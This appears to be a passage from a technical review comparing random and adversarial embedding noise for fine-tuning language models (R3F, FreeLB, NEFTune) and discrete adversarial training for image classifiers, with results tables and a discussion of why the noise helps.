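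With pretrained transformers, worst-case directions mostly lose their advantage over random ones. *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) keeps SMART's smoothness penalty but replaces the gradient search with a single random draw. The resulting method, R3F, needs one extra forward pass and no extra backward pass. If a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes, an R3F update takes the compute of 4 forward passes, compared with 3 for ordinary training and at least 6 for SMART or FreeLB. On three GLUE tasks, R3F had a higher median and a higher maximum than SMART over ten runs. R3F also scored 71.2 on CoLA against FreeLB's 71.1, but this is weaker evidence because it compares R3F's best run out of ten with FreeLB's median over five.

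Hua and colleagues made a broader comparison on BERT-large, with 25 runs per method. They tested Gaussian noise in all directions and noise only in directions towards a token's ten nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. They tested each kind with and without a penalty on the resulting changes in every layer.

| Training | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 70.13 | 87.57 | 60.54 | 89.38 |
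| Gaussian noise | 70.62 | 87.95 | 60.18 | 89.34 |
| neighbour noise | 73.14 | 87.41 | 61.62 | 90.07 |
| Gaussian noise and penalty | 73.31 | 88.50 | 63.35 | 90.23 |
| neighbour noise and penalty | 74.33 | 87.92 | 63.44 | 90.32 |
| SMART | 72.23 | 87.86 | 63.16 | 90.11 |
| FreeLB | 71.87 | 87.88 | 63.42 | 90.28 |

Gaussian noise alone had almost no effect, as the first-order argument predicts. With the penalty, it matched or beat SMART and FreeLB on most tasks. It did less well on RoBERTa-large, scoring 81.48 on RTE, compared with 80.99 for ordinary training and 82.85 for FreeLB. Neighbour noise with the penalty scored highest on all four tasks for that model, but the paper reports its MRPC accuracy as 90.25% in the main results and 88.64% in a later test that appears to use the same settings. The lower figure would put it behind FreeLB's 89.67%.

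Random noise also improved performance on unfamiliar data. Hua and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on SQuAD and tested it on six other question-answering datasets, with five runs per method. Average F1 rose from 62.9 with ordinary training to 63.6 with SMART, 63.5 with Gaussian noise and 63.7 with neighbour noise. These gains were larger than those on SQuAD, which were at most 0.3 points. On the biomedical questions, SMART lowered F1 by 0.3 points, while Gaussian noise raised it by 0.8. Aghajanyan and colleagues found smaller gains across languages. A multilingual model fine-tuned on English averaged 80.9% on XNLI's fifteen languages with ordinary training and 81.2% with R3F. English accuracy rose by the same 0.3 points, so the noise did not specifically improve transfer between languages.

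These results agree with two earlier comparisons in which random noise did about as well as worst-case noise on most distribution shifts. The main exception was HANS, where worst-case noise helped much more.

Random noise works better than expected from the smoothing formula, especially in experiments that scale it to the same tiny length as the adversarial perturbation. Dropout may be part of the reason. If the clean and noisy passes drop different internal units, the penalty also favours predictions that change little under dropout, and this effect could be much larger than that of the noise. Running the same penalty with the noise set to zero would test this.

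Aghajanyan and colleagues instead argue that ordinary fine-tuning discards general features learned in pretraining and that the noise penalty helps preserve them. To test this, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on film-review sentiment, froze it, and trained a single linear layer on top for each of six other tasks. Features from ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst results, SMART's were better, and those from R3F or a close variant were the best on every task. Their explanation also fits the finding that simply penalising movement away from the pretrained parameters improved RoBERTa's accuracy on unfamiliar sentiment data.

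### NEFTune and the length of answers

The largest reported effect of random noise comes from a generative model. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and machine-written answers. For each text, they drew every entry of the noise uniformly between −1 and 1 and multiplied it by $\alpha/\sqrt{Ld}$, where $L$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the length of an embedding and $\alpha$ was between 5 and 15. FreeLB draws its starting point the same way, so NEFTune is FreeLB without gradient ascent.

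The model's win rate rose from 29.79% to 64.69% on AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. The average win rate across four training datasets rose from 57.7% to 72.8%.

The noise also raised the average length of answers after training on Alpaca from 375 to 1,062 characters, and judges tend to prefer long answers. Jain and colleagues therefore tried other ways to lengthen the answers of a Llama 1 model trained without noise.

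| Model | Win rate, % | Average length, characters |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 32.4 | 375 |
| ordinary, prevented from stopping before 250 tokens | 38.6 | 1,111 |
| ordinary, asked for a "long and comprehensive" response | 48.0 | 621 |
| NEFTune | 62.0 | 1,058 |

Length alone explains little of NEFTune's gain, since forcing the model to keep writing added only 6 points. But changing the prompt without retraining recovered more than half of the gain. Much of NEFTune's effect may therefore be to make the model give fuller answers, which it could already do when asked.

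Human judges also favoured NEFTune, though by a smaller margin than GPT-4 did. The researchers themselves compared 140 pairs of answers in random order. They preferred NEFTune's answer in 88 cases and the ordinary model's in 30, with 22 ties. Excluding ties, NEFTune won 74.6% of the comparisons. Its win rate was 92.8% when GPT-4 compared the two models directly.

The effect also appeared in other models in the same study, but its size varied. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on a harder set of instructions, improved from 75.0% to 88.8%. The 7-billion version gained at most 5 points on Alpaca, with ChatGPT as the judge, when it was fine-tuned with a method that saves compute by updating only small added matrices.

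NEFTune suggests that training with noise reduces overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on its training data and a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and its answers to training prompts copied less of the reference wording. Scores on four multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed, so the paper is not evidence that noise makes a large model more accurate.

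Random perturbations again did better than adversarial ones in a direct comparison. With ChatGPT as the judge, Llama 1 had a win rate of 62.3% after ordinary training, 63.5% with a tuned version of FreeLB, which uses adversarial perturbations, and 67.5% with NEFTune, which uses random ones.

### Labels that stay valid

An altered training example helps only if its label is still correct. Zhu and colleagues perturbed embeddings partly because those perturbations can be kept small, whereas people have to check whether a word replacement preserves the label. Altinisik and colleagues attribute the accuracy losses from word swaps to wrong labels. They think back-translation and SSMBA avoided such losses because both methods use the whole context when rewriting a text.

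Human checks only partly support the explanation that word swaps reduce accuracy by making labels wrong. People gave TextFooler's altered film reviews the original label 92% of the time. If A2T's swaps preserved labels as often, only about 1.3% of the labels in a training pass would be wrong, which seems too few to explain A2T's 3.4-point accuracy loss when models are trained on MR and tested on Yelp.

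For embeddings, the closest available check is to see which token lies nearest to the perturbed vector. Jain and colleagues added noise to 5,200 Alpaca examples and found that the nearest token never changed for $\alpha$ up to 15, the largest value they used in training. Some tokens changed at 25 and above. This suggests that the noise left the wording recognisable, but it is weaker evidence about adversarial perturbations, which are chosen to raise the model's loss as much as possible.

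Embedding perturbations leave the label valid, which can explain why they do little harm but not why they improve accuracy. Tiny pixel changes also leave an image's label valid, yet adversarial training still lowered accuracy on clean photographs. Something else must account for the difference between images and text.

Text changes that are guaranteed to preserve the label would make a fairer comparison. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* comes close to this. It rewrites logical arguments by rule, for example turning "All A are B" into "If something is A, then it is B", which can't change whether the argument is valid. Training with a penalty for inconsistent predictions on the original and rewritten arguments was as accurate as FreeLB. But the reported accuracies imply that both methods made one error in about 190 test items and ordinary training made two, so the test was too easy to separate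 the methods.

### Directions that lead to other words

A related explanation relies on the data manifold, the thin, curved surface that realistic inputs are thought to occupy within the much larger space of possible inputs. Perturbed inputs that stay on this surface resemble data the model might encounter, while those that leave it prepare the model for inputs that never occur.

Hua and colleagues try to stay on this surface with their neighbour noise. Suppose a token is at (0, 0, 0) and its neighbours are at (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The method takes the differences between the token and its neighbours and makes them perpendicular, which gives (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). It then adds random multiples of these two vectors to the token, so the third coordinate never changes.

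Without the penalty, neighbour noise beat Gaussian noise by 2.5 points on RTE and 1.4 on CoLA in the BERT-large comparison. With 25 runs per method, differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, so the direction of the noise seems to matter even without an adversary. With the penalty, the advantage shrank to 1.0 point on RTE and 0.1 on CoLA, and Gaussian noise did better on MRPC.

The manifold explanation conflicts with the valid-label explanation, because moving a word in a realistic direction can reverse the sentiment. A word's neighbours can include its opposite, as with *good* and *bad* in the baseline model of Miyato and colleagues. Neighbour noise avoids this problem only because the perturbations are small. It also perturbs each token independently, so a sentence in which every word has moved towards a neighbour may not resemble any real sentence.

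### More specialised neurons

Altinisik and colleagues suggest that embedding perturbations make individual neurons more specialised, so that the model learns the task instead of memorising its training data. To test this, they fine-tuned BERT to label each word's part of speech, using ordinary training, LDS and PGD-AT. For each part of speech, they found the five most relevant neurons, listed the words that activated them most strongly, and counted how many belonged to that part of speech.

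| Part of speech | Ordinary | LDS | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| adjective | 2 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 10 |
| comparative adjective | 3 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 13 |
| modal verb | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| past-tense verb | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| colon or semicolon | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| third-person present verb | 4 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 10 |
| adverb | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
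| *-ing* verb | 10 of 12 | 14 of 18 | 15 of 15 |

Across all rows, 46% of the words matched after ordinary training, 53% after LDS and 66% after PGD-AT. PGD-AT did better on six parts of speech and worse on two. It had no matches for past-tense verbs, but this is partly an effect of the scoring. The five words listed were *expire*, *become*, *face*, *exist* and *disagree*, all verbs in another form. These neurons responded consistently to verbs, but they score no higher than neurons that respond to random words.

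A second test gave a different ranking. A linear model using only the ten highest-ranked neurons scored 34.2% with ordinary BERT, 38.6% with LDS and 35.3% with PGD-AT. Altinisik and colleagues call both improvements significant, but PGD-AT's is only 1.1 points and they report no variation between runs. LDS scored highest in this test, but it was also the method that lost more than 5 points on Yelp after training on short film reviews.

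The analysed neurons also come from models trained to label parts of speech, whereas the accuracy gains were in sentiment classification. The perturbations could make neurons more specialised without this affecting accuracy. A stronger test would be to identify specialised neurons in the sentiment classifiers, switch them off, and check whether PGD-AT's advantage on Yelp disappears.

### Is discreteness the cause?

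Work on images has produced the opposite account, that adversarial training helps language models because text is discrete. In *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022), Mao, Chen and colleagues argue that a person might write the typo in an adversarial text, whereas adversarial pixel noise never occurs naturally. Training on realistic mistakes should therefore improve accuracy, and image models should benefit too if images are made more like text.

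Their method uses VQGAN, an image generator that represents an image as a grid of "visual words" from a fixed codebook. The method first reconstructs the training image from its visual words and computes the gradient of the classifier's loss on the reconstruction. It then adds a multiple of this gradient to the original image and encodes and decodes the result with VQGAN. This changes some of the visual words, and the classifier trains on the decoded image.

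Accuracy rose in these vision experiments, whereas adversarial training usually lowers it. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, rose from 76.13% to 76.52% on ImageNet photographs, from 36.2% to 41.9% on drawings, cartoons and other renditions of the same objects, and from 24.1% to 27.3% on sketches. A vision transformer gained 1.6 points on the photographs and 7.9 on the renditions.

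A basic problem with discreteness as an explanation of the gains in language models is that continuous perturbations also produce gains. FreeLB, one of the two works that Mao and colleagues cite for those gains, uses continuous perturbations. In the sentiment comparison by Altinisik and colleagues, the continuous PGD-AT perturbations raised accuracy, while the discrete word swaps lowered it.

The image experiments suggest that realism matters more than discreteness. Mao and colleagues tried five discrete ways of turning images into codes. The two with the most faithful reconstructions gave 76.52% accuracy on ImageNet. The other three gave between 75.23% and 75.88%, less than ordinary training. Reducing the codebook from 16,384 entries to 256 made no difference to that accuracy while the reconstructions stayed good.

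The accuracy gain may not come from the adversarial perturbations either. When Mao and colleagues set the perturbation size to zero, so that the networks trained on plain reconstructions, accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed high but robustness was lowest. The adversarial perturbations therefore mattered mainly for robustness, and realistic variation in the training images may have been enough to improve accuracy.
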